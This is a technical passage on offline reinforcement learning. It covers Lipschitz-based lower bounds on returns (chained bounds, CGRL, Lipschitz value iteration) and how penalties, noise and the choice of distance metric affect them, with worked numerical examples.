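$L_N$ is the Lipschitz constant of the return over $N$ remaining steps, the finite-horizon version of the series derived earlier for $L^*$. The proof bounds the effect of each jump along the chain in turn. The first jump, from the true start to the first recorded state, changes the return over all $H$ steps by at most $L_H j_0$. From that recorded state, we know the reward and the next state exactly. The second jump then changes the return over the remaining $H-1$ steps by at most $L_{H-1}j_1$, and the argument repeats until no steps are left.

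In a two-step example with $L_r=L_T=1$, the recorded rewards are 1 and 2, and each step has a jump of 0.1. The first jump can change the first reward by up to 0.1. It can also change the next state by up to 0.1, which can change the second reward by up to another 0.1, so the penalty for the first jump is 0.2. The second jump can affect only the second reward, so its penalty is 0.1. The return is therefore at least $1-0.2+2-0.1=2.7$.

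*Contributions to Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Fonteneau, 2011) presents a 2009 version of the bound that covers state-dependent policies and continuous actions. The jump then includes the distance between the recorded action and the one the policy would take. As in the discounted case, $L_T(1+L_\pi)$ replaces $L_T$ in the formula. With $L_\pi=1$, the constant for two remaining steps rises from 2 to 3, and the bound in the example falls to 2.6.

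Every chain gives a valid bound, so the aim is to find the chain that gives the tightest one. With 1,000 recorded transitions and 10 steps there are $10^{30}$ chains, but the search doesn't have to enumerate them. The penalty for a jump depends only on the two transitions it connects and the number of steps left. This makes the search a shortest-path problem, which the Viterbi algorithm solves by working through the steps one at a time and storing only the best chain for each transition. The number of jump evaluations grows in proportion to the number of steps and the square of the number of transitions, and is about $10^7$ here.

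The same search can choose the actions. If any recorded transition may follow any other, the best chain gives a sequence of actions and a guaranteed minimum return for it. This is the Cautious Generalization Reinforcement Learning (CGRL) algorithm. It fixes all actions in advance, which loses nothing in a deterministic environment with a known starting state.

### How tight the chained bound is

Fonteneau and colleagues prove that the bound falls short of the true return by at most $C\alpha$. The covering radius $\alpha$, measured separately for each action, is the largest distance from any state to the nearest state where the data contain that action. A value for $C$ comes from a chain that uses the nearest recorded transition with the required action at each step, so that no jump is longer than $\alpha$. The sum of the recorded rewards then differs from the true return by at most $\alpha(L_1+\dots+L_H)$,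 and the penalty subtracts at most the same amount again, so $C=2(L_1+\dots+L_H)$. With $L_r=L_T=1$ and 10 steps, $C=110$, so a covering radius of 0.01 gives a shortfall of at most 1.1.

CGRL must find an optimal sequence once $C\alpha$ is smaller than the gap between the best return and the next-best return. Suppose that gap is 2 and each sequence's lower bound is at most 1.1 below its true return. An optimal sequence then has a bound within 1.1 of the best return, while every other sequence has a bound at least 2 below the best return, because its bound cannot exceed its true return.

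The guarantee weakens quickly when the dynamics move nearby states apart. With $L_r=1$ and 20 steps left, the constant is 20 if $L_T=1$ and about 187 if $L_T=1.2$. But the constant multiplies only the jumps, and a chain that follows one recorded trajectory from beginning to end has none after the first, because each transition starts where the previous one ended. A starting state close to a good recorded trajectory can therefore have a useful bound even if the system is unstable and the data cover little of the state space.

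Fonteneau and colleagues illustrate CGRL on a variant of the puddle world, in which a robot crosses a plane to reach an area of high reward and a puddle with large negative rewards lies in the way. They compare it with fitted Q iteration, which repeats the Bellman backup on recorded transitions and fits a regression after each round, here using ensembles of randomised trees. On a dataset that covers the reachable area uniformly, both methods drive the robot around the puddle and earn similar returns. On a second dataset, which lacks the transitions with highly negative rewards, CGRL still drives the robot around the puddle, but fitted Q iteration sends it straight through because the trees fill the gap with values from the harmless area around it.

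This is only one example, and the gap in it was dangerous. CGRL would also avoid a harmless gap if crossing it required large enough jumps. Fonteneau and colleagues describe the bound it computed as rather conservative even on the full dataset.

Part of the looseness comes from the method itself. The tightest bound is the lowest return in any environment that fits both the data and the two constants. *Min Max Generalization for Two-Stage Deterministic Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning* (Fonteneau, Ernst and colleagues, 2012) proves that computing it is NP-hard, even for two steps, so an efficient general algorithm is unlikely to exist. CGRL uses the same recorded transition to bound both the first reward and the state that follows. Choosing the best transition for each separately gives a slightly tighter bound, and a relaxation that combines all the constraints gives a tighter one still.

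On a small linear problem with two state coordinates and two actions, the tightest of these three bounds was much higher on average than the other two, which were close to each other. All three bounds led to actions with the same return when the data lay on a regular grid, but when the data were placed randomly, the tightest bound led to actions with higher returns on average.

### Lipschitz value iteration

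The interval estimates of Tang and colleagues extend the approach to discounted tasks with no fixed end. They evaluate a given policy $\pi$ in a deterministic environment and assume that $Q^\pi$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\eta$. Their algorithm stores one number $q_i$ per recorded pair and alternates two operations:

$$Q_t(x)=\max_i\big[q_{t,i}-\eta\,d(x,x_i)\big],\qquad q_{t+1,i}=r_i+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi(s'_i)}\big[Q_t(s'_i,a')\big].$$

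Each iteration first builds the lower envelope from the current values, then uses that envelope to compute a backup at each recorded pair. A mirrored version with upper envelopes gives an upper bound. The recursion doesn't use a network, so there is no network Lipschitz constant $\hat L$ to control.

The starting values are

$$q_{0,i}=\frac{r_i-\gamma\eta\,\mathbb{E}[d(x_i,x'_i)]}{1-\gamma},$$

where $x'_i$ is the next state together with the policy's action there. This is the value of a broken trajectory that uses one recorded transition forever, jumping back from $x'_i$ to $x_i$ after every step and paying $\eta$ times the distance.

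These values are already lower bounds. By the Lipschitz assumption, $Q^\pi(x'_i)$ is at least $Q^\pi(x_i)-\eta\,d(x_i,x'_i)$, so

$$Q^\pi(x_i)\;\ge\;r_i+\gamma\big(Q^\pi(x_i)-\eta\,\mathbb{E}[d(x_i,x'_i)]\big),$$

and solving for $Q^\pi(x_i)$ gives $Q^\pi(x_i)\ge q_{0,i}$. Each later round preserves this property. If every $q_{t,i}$ is at or below the true value, so is the envelope built on them, at every pair. Its backup is then at or below the backup of $Q^\pi$, which is $Q^\pi$ itself. The bounds also never get worse from one round to the next, because the first backup can only raise the starting values and both operations preserve order. A user can stop after any round and still have a valid lower bound.

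In the example with one transition and $\eta=5$, the starting value at state 0 is $-0.99\times5\times0.05/0.01=-24.75$. This is the true value, so further rounds change nothing. The upper bound from the same data is 24.75. The interval is this wide because the data are consistent with both the actual reward of −0.25 at state 0.05 and a reward of +0.25 there.

The largest change in each round is at most $\gamma$ times the largest change in the round before, so after $t$ rounds the values are within $c\,\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$ of their limit, where $c$ is the largest change in the first round. Tang and colleagues ran 100 rounds at $\gamma=0.95$ in their first experiment, which brings the remaining error below 12% of $c$. At $\gamma=0.99$ the same accuracy would take about 670 rounds.

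How wide the final interval can be follows from the same recursion. Let $w$ be its largest width at a recorded pair and $\rho$ the covering radius. At a next pair within $\rho$ of the data, the width is at most $w+2\eta\rho$, and the backup multiplies it by $\gamma$. So $w\le\gamma(w+2\eta\rho)$, and adding $2\eta\rho$ for pairs away from the data gives a width of at most

$$\frac{2\eta\rho}{1-\gamma}$$

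anywhere. For $\eta=5$, $\rho=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.99$ this is 50, whereas exact measurements of the function at the same points would leave an interval of at most 0.5. The derivation needs the data to be close only to the next pairs that the policy produces and to the pairs where evaluation starts, so data concentrated along the policy's path can give a much smaller width than the covering radius of the whole space suggests.

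The algorithm doesn't use everything the data imply. Tang and colleagues require each recorded value to be at least its backup, rather than equal to it, and write that this loses no tightness. That is true if the data cover every pair, but not for a finite dataset. Let $\eta=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, and suppose one recorded pair leads back to itself with reward 0.01, so its value is exactly 1. A second recorded pair, 0.1 away, earns 0 and leads to a pair $z$ about 10 units from all the data. The second pair is worth at least 0.9, so $z$ must be worth at least $0.9/0.99\approx0.91$. But the lower envelope puts $z$ at about −9, because the algorithm passes values only from next pairs to earlier ones.

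### Computing cost and experiments

Each round computes a maximum over $n$ recorded pairs for each of $n$ backups, and repeats this for every action sampled from the policy. A million transitions require $10^{12}$ distances per round for each sampled action. Tang and colleagues reduce the work by drawing a random subset of the data in each round, building the envelope from that subset and updating only its members. For the lower bound, each update keeps the larger of the old and new values. An envelope on fewer points is never higher, so the result is still a lower bound, though possibly a looser one. For 3,000 transitions, subsets of 500 reduce the distances per round from 9 million to 250,000.

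They first tested the method on an artificial task with one-dimensional states and actions, where they chose $Q^\pi$ in advance and computed rewards to match. The data consisted of 30 trajectories of 100 steps, with $\eta=2$ and $\gamma=0.95$. The intervals narrowed as data were added, and subsets of 500 gave almost the same width as the full dataset. In this task, each step under the policy shrinks the distance between states to a fifth of what it was. The general formula for the Lipschitz constant of $Q^\pi$ doesn't account for this shrinking and gives no finite bound, so they needed a known value function to set $\eta$.

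Tang and colleagues compared their lower bound on a pendulum task with one from Thomas and colleagues, who reweight recorded trajectories by how likely the evaluated policy was to produce them. On a scale where the true return is 1, the Lipschitz bound was −0.13 with two trajectories, 0.70 with ten and 0.85 with thirty. The reweighting bound stayed near zero because a product of 100 probability ratios is almost always tiny. However, it holds with 95% confidence and needs no Lipschitz constant, while the Lipschitz bound is certain only if $\eta$ is large enough. For the pendulum, Tang and colleagues measured distance in features taken from a pretrained network and set $\eta$ to about twice the size of that network's last layer. This choice doesn't prove that $Q^\pi$ obeys the limit.

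The last test used a simulator of HIV treatment with six health indicators and four possible treatments. With $\eta=40$, the intervals again narrowed as the amount of data grew. This test used a lower $\gamma$ of 0.75 to get a reasonable Lipschitz constant from the formula $L_r/(1-\gamma L_T)$. Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.95 to 0.75 raises the formula's upper limit on $L_T$ from 1.05 to 1.33 and reduces the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the interval width from 20 to 4. But it also changes the quantity being bounded. A reward ten steps ahead counts for 6% of its size at $\gamma=0.75$, compared with 60% at $\gamma=0.95$, so the later effects of a drug schedule have little influence on the evaluation.

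It is also unclear whether the formula applies to this policy. Tang and colleagues prove it for the optimal policy and for policies that ignore the state, and recommend it for policies close to the optimum. A policy that chooses among four treatments according to the patient's condition has to switch abruptly between treatments at some states, where $Q^\pi$ can jump.

### Penalising rewards and penalising values

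A penalty subtracted from a finished estimate counts once. A penalty subtracted from the reward at every step enters every later backup as well, and its total effect on the value is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\lambda\,d(x_t,D)\Big],$$

where $x_t$ is the pair visited at step $t$. If the policy stays at distance $d$ from the data, this equals $\lambda d/(1-\gamma)$. With $\lambda=8$, $d=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty is 0.4 if charged once and 40 if charged at every step.

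The larger penalty may look excessive, but it matches the largest error that the backups can build up. In the one-transition example, the weight $\hat L+L^*=8$ makes the penalty 0.4 at state 0.05. Suppose that we either subtract it from the finished estimate or subtract it inside every backup and let the learned function, still rising at rate 3, settle again:

| | At state 0 (recorded) | At state 0.05 (unseen) |
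|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 14.85 | 15.00 |
| Penalty after training | 14.85 | 14.60 |
| Penalty inside every backup | −24.75 | −25.00 |
| True value | −24.75 | −25.00 |

Lowering the next state's value by 0.4 inside the backup is the same as lowering the current reward by $0.99\times0.4=0.396$. Subtracted at every step, this gives a discounted total of 39.6, which is the whole error at the recorded state. The single penalty fails because its theorem also requires subtracting $\varepsilon$, which is 39.6 here.

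The match is exact because the example is a worst case. If the true reward were zero in every state, the true value would also be zero, and the estimate that includes penalties in the backup would be about 25 too low. Penalizing every step amounts to assuming that the reward is as bad as the Lipschitz constant permits at every visit to an unseen pair.

The accumulated penalty also depends on how often the policy leaves the data. If the policy is 0.05 away from the data at the first step and at every tenth step after that, and otherwise follows recorded pairs, the total is about 4.2. Similarly, only the jumps in a broken trajectory add to the penalty.

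Penalty weights on rewards are therefore not directly comparable to penalty weights on finished value estimates. At $\gamma=0.99$, a weight of 1 on rewards can lower values by as much as a weight of 100 on finished estimates, and this ratio depends on $\gamma$.

A reward penalty alone also doesn't guarantee a lower bound. If the rewards and transitions are correct at every pair, any non-negative penalty keeps the estimate at or below its own backup under $\pi$, so the earlier condition applies. Offline, the backup at an unseen pair uses guessed rewards or next states, so the penalty must be at least as large as the resulting error in the backup. If the guess copies the reward and next state of the nearest recorded pair, that error is at most $(L_r+\gamma L_T L_V)\,d$, where $L_V$ is the Lipschitz constant of the current state-value estimate.

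### Random transitions and noisy rewards

In a deterministic environment, every recorded transition gives a valid lower bound, and the maximum is the tightest of them. This fails in a random environment, because each recorded outcome is only one sample and the maximum selects the most favorable one. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.1 to a state with reward 10, and otherwise to a state with reward 0, so its expected return is 1. If the dataset contains 20 attempts, there is an 88% chance that at least one of them reached the reward. The best chain then uses a successful attempt, needs no jump, and gives a supposed lower bound of 10. More data make this error more likely.

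Noisy rewards cause a similar error in Lipschitz value iteration. Suppose a state-action pair leads back to itself with a reward of +1 or −1, each with probability one half, so that its value is 0. The lower bound takes a maximum over backed-up values, so if the data contain both outcomes, it always uses the reward of +1. At $\gamma=0.99$ it converges to 100, while the upper bound, which takes a minimum, converges to −100.

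If reward noise never exceeds a known $b$, subtracting $b$ in every backup restores the lower bound, but the subtractions add up to $b/(1-\gamma)$. Random transitions are harder to handle this way, because the noise in the target is then the spread of the next state's value. In the worst case this spread is the full range of values, and subtracting it leaves no useful bound.

Averaging returns avoids selecting for lucky outcomes. In *Model-Free Monte Carlo-like Policy Evaluation*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues (2010) build $p$ broken trajectories for a given policy and average their returns. At each step they take the unused transition whose state and action are closest to the current state and the policy's action. This choice does not depend on the transition's outcome, so transitions with lucky outcomes are no more likely to be chosen. Each transition is used at most once, so a lucky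 one cannot enter several trajectories.

If the returns of real trajectories have standard deviation $\sigma$, the estimate's average error is at most $C'\alpha'$ and its standard deviation at most

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt p}+2C'\alpha'.$$

Here $\alpha'$ measures how sparse the data are, and $C'$ is the sum of the constants $L_1$ to $L_H$ with the policy's constant included. Raising $p$ averages out more noise but uses up the closest transitions, so later trajectories contain longer jumps.

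For $H=10$, $L_r=L_T=1$ and a policy that ignores the state, $C'=55$. With $\sigma=1$, $p=100$ and $\alpha'=0.001$, the average error is at most 0.055 and the standard deviation at most 0.21. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, subtracting 0.97 from the estimate gives a lower bound that holds with probability at least 95%. The bound requires knowing $\sigma$ and the Lipschitz constants, and it applies to one policy chosen in advance. Searching for the policy with the highest estimate would again favor policies whose estimates are high by luck.

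An algorithm can also average neighbouring targets inside each backup, as Hong and colleagues do with ordinary labels, but the remaining noise accumulates over backups. If targets have a standard deviation of 1, averaging 100 neighbours leaves a typical error of 0.1 per backup. Subtracting 0.1 in every backup lowers the learned value by up to 10 at $\gamma=0.99$, and limiting that reduction to 1 requires 10,000 neighbours.

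Zhu and Yu use a learned transition model instead of neighbours. They fit a function $\hat f$ that predicts the next state, and record the residual, observed minus predicted next state, for each of the $N$ transitions. To compute a backup at any pair, recorded or not, they add each residual to the model's prediction, move any result outside the state space to the nearest point in it, and average the values of the $N$ resulting states. A lucky residual therefore has a weight of only $1/N$. Repeated backups converge, as exact ones do, and Zhu and Yu prove that, under further conditions, the limit approaches the optimal values as the data grow.

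Their backup contains no distance penalty, and it estimates $Q^*$ rather than bounding it from below. It also assumes that the noise has the same distribution everywhere, so if one action is safe and another is a gamble, residuals from the gamble enter the safe action's backup too. Far from the data, the estimate depends on how well $\hat f$ extrapolates, because the residuals measure its errors only at recorded pairs.

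## Choosing and computing the distance to the data

In every bound so far, a Lipschitz constant multiplies a distance, so doubling all distances halves the constant and leaves the bound unchanged. Other changes to the metric can alter which recorded pairs count as near, and can make a useful bound vacuous. *Provably adaptive reinforcement learning in metric spaces* (2020) assumes that $Q^*$ is Lipschitz with respect to a given metric, which in practice the designer has to supply.

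*Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) describes two extreme cases. If any two different states are 1 apart, every bounded function is Lipschitz, but the constant can be as large as the whole range of values, so the bound gives no information about an unseen state. If all states are 0 apart, only constant functions are Lipschitz, and a penalty based on that distance is always zero.

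### Units decide which record is nearest

In this example, a vehicle's state is its position and speed, and its actions range from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration). The vehicle is at 10 metres and moves at 5 metres per second. The dataset contains two state-action pairs close to this state. One is full braking at 10.4 metres and 5 metres per second, and the other is full acceleration at 10 metres and 5.2 metres per second. The table gives the nearest recorded pair, by straight-line distance, for each of three possible actions.

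| Action | Speed in metres per second | Speed in kilometres per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Brake (−1) | braking record, 0.40 | braking record, 0.40 |
| Coast (0) | acceleration record, 1.02 | braking record, 1.08 |
| Accelerate (1) | acceleration record, 0.20 | acceleration record, 0.72 |

Suppose the network gives both braking and acceleration a value of 10, and $\lambda=8$. If speed is measured in metres per second, the penalised estimates are 6.8 for braking and 8.4 for acceleration, so the policy accelerates. If speed is measured in kilometres per hour, the estimate for acceleration drops to about 4.2, so the policy brakes.

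With the right constant for each set of units, both bounds are valid, but one is much looser. Suppose the true value changes by at most 10 per metre and by at most 1 per metre per second. For changes of state, the straight-line constant is about 10 in both units, because position dominates it. The true values of the two acceleration pairs differ by at most 0.2, but the bound allows a difference of 2.0 in metres per second and 7.2 in kilometres per hour. Weighting each coordinate by its own limit removes this slack:

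$$d(x,y)=\sum_j g_j\,|x_j-y_j|,$$

where $g_j$ is the most that the value can change per unit of coordinate $j$. Moving from $x$ to $y$ one coordinate at a time shows that the Lipschitz constant in this metric is at most 1. So the best scale for a coordinate is its effect on the value, which we don't know before we have learned the value function.

### Normalised states and raw actions

The usual substitute is to scale each state coordinate by its spread in the data. Normalising subtracts the coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the choice of units doesn't matter. But a coordinate's spread doesn't reliably indicate its effect, and a sensor reading that barely changes and affects nothing gets the same weight as the height of a robot's torso. The scale also depends on the dataset. If torso height varies a tenth as much in an expert's data as in a beginner's, the same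 physical difference counts ten times as much in the expert's dataset, so a penalty weight tuned on one dataset may not suit the other.

Wanjari normalises the states but not the actions, because the size of a motor command has a physical meaning. This choice also affects how much states and actions each contribute to the distance. For HalfCheetah's 17 normalised state coordinates, the squared distance between two independent samples averages 34. If its 6 action coordinates are spread evenly between −1 and 1, they add an average of only 4. States would then account for about nine tenths of the squared distance between two random state-action pairs.

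Ran, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Regularization with Dataset Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, make the weight explicit. They multiply state differences by a number $\beta$:

$$d_\beta(x,D)=\min_i\sqrt{\beta^2\lVert s-s_i\rVert^2+\lVert a-a_i\rVert^2}.$$

The method pulls the policy's action towards the action in the nearest recorded pair. When $\beta$ is very large, that pair almost always comes from the same state, and the policy copies the data. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the policy's action counts as near the data if it is close to an action recorded in any state.

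Ran and colleagues test their method on a line of 102 cells with the goal at the right end. In the hardest dataset, even-numbered cells contain only steps to the left (−1), and odd-numbered cells contain one step to the right (+1) for every 99 to the left. From an even cell, the action +1 is $\beta$ away from the same action in a neighbouring cell and 2 away from the recorded action in its own cell. The nearest record is therefore a step to the right when $\beta$ is below 2 and a step to the left when it is above 2. Their method always reached the goal on this dataset, while two methods that constrain the policy to the actions recorded in each state did not. On a Hopper dataset, $\beta$ values of 1, 2 and 5 worked well, while 0.1 and 1,000 gave poor results.

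A small $\beta$ can also increase the Lipschitz constant. If $Q^*$ has constant $L^*$ in the unweighted metric, its constant in the weighted metric can be as large as $L^*/\beta$ for $\beta<1$, because points that are close in the weighted metric may have very different states. At $\beta=0.1$, a valid penalty weight may have to be ten times as large as in the unweighted metric.

### Distance and local density

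Wanjari's theorem uses the distance to the nearest recorded pair, but the algorithm uses the mean distance to the ten nearest. The mean is never smaller, so a weight that gives a lower bound with the nearest distance also gives one with the mean, only a looser one. (This applies to the raw mean. The algorithm goes on to rescale it and sets the penalty to zero for the densest 30% of the recorded pairs.)

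The distance to the nearest recorded pair can be much smaller than the mean distance to the nearest ten. Suppose a new pair is 0.1 from one recorded pair and 2 from each of the next nine. The nearest distance is 0.1 and the mean is 1.81, so with $\lambda=8$ the penalties are 0.8 and about 14.5. The larger penalty is far too cautious if the nearby record has an accurate value. But if that value comes from a single noisy outcome, the lack of other close records is a reason for doubt, and a penalty based on the nearest distance doesn't reflect it.

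The mean distance to $k$ neighbours is a measure of local density. A small ball of radius $r$ in $p$ dimensions has a volume proportional to $r^p$, so the radius needed to enclose $k$ points is proportional to

$$\Big(\frac{k}{\text{density}}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

In 5 dimensions, reducing the data density by a factor of 1,000 makes the neighbours about 4 times as far away. In 23 dimensions, it makes them only 1.35 times as far away, so the distance to them barely distinguishes well-covered regions from sparse ones.

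The mean distance is usually positive at recorded pairs, whereas the nearest distance is always zero there. Wanjari's algorithm needs a positive distance because it computes penalties only for recorded transitions. These penalties lower the rewards of rare recorded pairs, and they affect unseen actions only through what the network learns from those pairs.

### Many coordinates and pixels

Distances between random points become more alike as the number of coordinates grows. If two points each have $p$ independent coordinates, uniform between 0 and 1, the squared difference in each coordinate averages $1/6$ with a standard deviation of about 0.2. The mean of the summed squared differences grows in proportion to $p$, but their standard deviation grows only in proportion to $\sqrt p$. The standard deviation of the distance, divided by its mean, is therefore about $0.6/\sqrt p$, which is 12%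 for 23 coordinates and 0.7% for the 7,056 pixels of an 84-by-84 image. For images of that size, even the nearest of a million random points is only about 3% closer than the average one. A distance penalty would then subtract almost the same amount everywhere and could hardly separate good predictions from bad ones.

Distances between real images vary more than this because neighbouring pixels tend to change together, but they vary for reasons that have little to do with value. Suppose a game shows a white ball of 2 by 2 pixels on a black background, with brightness running from 0 to 1. If the ball moves to a place that doesn't overlap its old one, eight pixels change by 1 and the distance is $\sqrt8\approx2.8$. The distance is the same whether the ball has moved two pixels or sixty, and whether or not it has passed the paddle. Brightening the whole 84 by 84 image by 0.05 changes nothing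 in the game, yet it moves the image by $84\times0.05=4.2$.

With such states, the search for a neighbour nearly always returns a record from the same image. The vehicle could use an action recorded in a slightly different state, but that state is too far away for the search to return it. Ran and colleagues note that their method then amounts to copying the recorded behaviour, and suggest measuring distance in a learned, lower-dimensional representation.

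### Distances between learned features

A neural network turns its input into a list of internal numbers, or features, before it computes an output. The distance between two pairs $x$ and $y$ can be defined as $\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert$, where $\phi(x)$ denotes the features of $x$. If the features come from the last hidden layer of the Q-network, then $\hat Q(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)+b$, and the learned function's Lipschitz constant $\hat L$ in this metric is at most $\lVert w\rVert$, which is easy to compute. Tang and colleagues used features of this kind for their pendulum intervals.

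The true function $Q^*$ is harder to handle, because it has no Lipschitz constant in the feature metric if two state-action pairs have the same features but different true values. This is called feature collapse, and offline data can make it more likely. If the recorded action is always the same function of the state, a network can fit every target while ignoring the action, so that all actions in a state have identical features. Any unseen action in a recorded state is then at zero feature distance from the data, and the penalty is zero for the actions it is meant to correct.

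Feature distances are safe if the features change neither too slowly nor too quickly:

$$c\,\lVert x-y\rVert\;\le\;\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(y)\rVert\;\le\;C\,\lVert x-y\rVert,\qquad c>0.$$

The lower limit rules out collapse and ensures that the Lipschitz constant of $Q^*$ in the feature metric is at most $L^*/c$. Because of the upper limit, a penalty with weight $L^*/c$ in the feature metric is at most $C/c$ times the penalty with weight $L^*$ in the original metric, or 20 times for $c=0.1$ and $C=2$.

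The lower limit is difficult to enforce. Training can penalise features that respond too weakly to small changes of input, but this works only locally. For example, the map $t\mapsto(\cos t,\sin t)$ moves at constant speed but sends 0 and $2\pi$ to the same point. A continuous map into fewer dimensions cannot meet the limit over a whole box of inputs, because it must send some different inputs to the same point. This does no harm if those inputs have the same value.

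### Metrics built from rewards and transitions

Bisimulation metrics define states as close when the same actions lead to similar rewards and similar next states. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first published in 2004, introduced them for environments with finitely many states. In the form that Le Lan and colleagues use, the metric is the smallest solution of

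$$d(s,t)=\max_a\Big(|r(s,a)-r(t,a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(s,a),P(t,a)\big)\Big),$$

where $P(s,a)$ is the distribution of next states and $W_d$ is the Wasserstein distance, with the cost of moving probability measured by $d$ itself. Starting from $d_0=0$ and repeatedly inserting the current $d_n$ on the right converges to this solution.

The proof that this metric bounds differences in value runs alongside value iteration. Start with $V_0=0$, so that $|V_0(s)-V_0(t)|\le d_0(s,t)$ holds trivially. Suppose the inequality holds after $n$ rounds. Then $V_n$ has Lipschitz constant 1 with respect to $d_n$, and its averages under two distributions differ by at most their Wasserstein distance. Two maxima over the same actions differ by at most the largest difference for a single action, so

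$$|V_{n+1}(s)-V_{n+1}(t)|\le\max_a\Big(|r(s,a)-r(t,a)|+\gamma\,W_{d_n}\big(P(s,a),P(t,a)\big)\Big)=d_{n+1}(s,t).$$

Letting $n$ grow gives $|V^*(s)-V^*(t)|\le d(s,t)$. The same step for a single action shows that $Q^*(\cdot,a)$ also has Lipschitz constant 1. Ferns and colleagues prove the result for a rescaled metric whose distances never exceed 1. With their usual scaling, the right-hand side becomes $d(s,t)/(1-\gamma)$, so at $\gamma=0.99$ the bound on the difference in value between two states 0.05 apart is 5. They extend the approach to continuous states in *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012).

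The condition $\gamma L_T<1$ is no longer needed, but the distances can now be large even between states that are close in ordinary distance, and they are harder to compute. In the doubling system described earlier, the states 0 and $2^{-10}$ are about 0.001 apart in ordinary distance, but their values differ by 3.9. Their bisimulation distance is also 3.9, because it adds up the discounted differences in reward along the two paths. Computing it requires knowing where both paths lead.

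For an unseen action this requirement is circular. The natural distance between two state-action pairs is

$$|r(s,a)-r(t,b)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(s,a),P(t,b)\big),$$

and it bounds $|Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(t,b)|$ by the same argument. If the dataset doesn't contain action $a$ in state $s$, it contains neither the reward nor the next state that the formula needs.

The metric can also overstate how much states differ. Suppose two states have the same good action, worth 10, and a bad action worth 0 in one state and −8 in the other. Their optimal values are equal, but the distance between them is 8. Two earlier states that lead to them can have the same $Q^*$ for every action and still be $8\gamma$ apart, because of a bad action that no optimal policy takes. The metric is also slow to compute. Le Lan and colleagues report that the running time grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of states, so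 doubling the number of states takes more than 32 times as long.

### Learning a metric from the same data

Dadashi, Rezaeifar and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pseudometric Learning*, train a network to approximate a distance of this type from recorded transitions. For pairs $x_1$ and $x_2$ with next states $s'_1$ and $s'_2$, the target is

$$d(x_1,x_2)=|r_1-r_2|+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'}\big[d\big((s'_1,a'),(s'_2,a')\big)\big],$$

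where $a'$ is a uniformly random action. They average over actions because a maximum is overly pessimistic, hard to estimate for continuous actions and liable to make training unstable.

With averages in place of maxima, the distance is no longer guaranteed to bound differences in $Q^*$. The earlier induction then shows only that it bounds differences in the value of a policy that acts at random. A good action that is rare among all possible actions hardly affects the distance. Suppose two pairs earn the same reward and lead to states with 100 possible actions. One action earns 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, every other action earns 0 in both, and the episode then ends. With $\gamma=0.99$, the two pairs are 0.099 apart, but their optimal values differ by 9.9.

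Learning the distance offline also reintroduces extrapolation. The target uses distances between random actions in the next states, and most of these state-action pairs are not in the data. Dadashi and colleagues acknowledge the similarity to ordinary value learning, but argue that the estimates are unlikely to diverge because training minimises a positive quantity. They may be right, but stable estimates can still be wrong. Their proof that the sampled updates converge assumes that the data cover all state-action pairs.

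If every recorded reward is zero, a distance of zero between all pairs satisfies the equation, so the learned metric can't be used to detect gaps in the data. Dadashi and colleagues observed a milder form of this problem in a grid world with one rewarding cell, where states far from the reward tended to merge. The method also assumes a deterministic environment. If a state-action pair earns +1 or −1 with equal probability, two samples of its reward differ by 1 on average, so its learned distance from itself is positive.

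Dadashi and colleagues compared the learned distance with straight-line distance in an otherwise identical algorithm, using ten training runs per dataset. On scores where 100 represents expert performance, the learned distance averaged 48.0 on twelve locomotion datasets and the straight-line distance averaged 47.0. On twelve datasets from a simulated robot hand, the averages were 45.0 and 43.2. Individual results typically varied by several points between runs, and one hand dataset (moving a ball, with expert data) accounts for the learned distance's entire lead on the hand datasets. Without any distance term, the averages were 7.3 for locomotion and −0.6 for the hand, so in these tasks including a distance term mattered far more than the choice of distance. They expect learned metrics to matter more for images, which these tasks don't include.

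### The cost of the search

Comparing a pair with every record takes time proportional to the size of the dataset. Computing distances for 256 pairs per step over a million training steps, with a dataset of a million records, would require about $2.6\times10^{14}$ distances. A k-d tree splits the data in half along one coordinate, then splits each half again, so that a search can skip whole branches. Ran and colleagues give an average search time proportional to the logarithm of the dataset's size. Using a k-d tree, their method ran faster than CQL on a Hopper dataset, where a pair has 14 coordinates.

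The tree speeds up the search less as coordinates are added. A tree over a million records is about 20 levels deep, so with 23 coordinates, no path through it can split on all of them. The search then has to check many more branches. Ran and colleagues expect the search to become a bottleneck for large datasets and for images.

Dadashi and colleagues do most of the work before training, by finding the nearest recorded states of every state in the dataset. This took at most a couple of hours on about 50 processors for two million transitions. During training, they compare a new action only with the actions recorded in those nearest states. Wanjari precomputes the penalties and looks up just one per transition, which is possible because the method never looks up an unseen action. Li and colleagues avoid the search by training a network to estimate how far an action is from those recorded in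 a state.

A lower bound remains valid when the nearest-neighbour search is approximate, as long as the final distance is exact. The search may return a recorded pair that isn't the nearest, which makes the distance too long, the penalty larger than necessary and the bound looser. Some fast methods compress the records and can underestimate the distance, which can make the bound invalid. A network trained to predict the distance can err in either direction. If the metric is learned, any further training changes the distances and makes the stored neighbours out of date.

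### Whether distance predicts the error

The Lipschitz bound sets a maximum error at each distance from the data, but the actual error can be anything up to that maximum. For example, a network that was exact everywhere would satisfy the bound and show no correlation between distance and error. How closely error and distance are related in practice has to be measured, and the evidence from these methods is mostly indirect.

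Ran and colleagues trained four existing offline methods on a Hopper dataset for 3,000 steps. Every 100 steps they ran the current policy and measured the mean distance from the state-action pairs it visited to the data. Returns were lower when this distance was larger. They suspect that the value function is more accurate when the distance is small, but they did not measure value errors in this test. A simpler explanation is that an untrained policy makes the robot fall over, which gives a low return and takes the robot into unusual states. Return and distance can therefore both improve during training without either causing the other.

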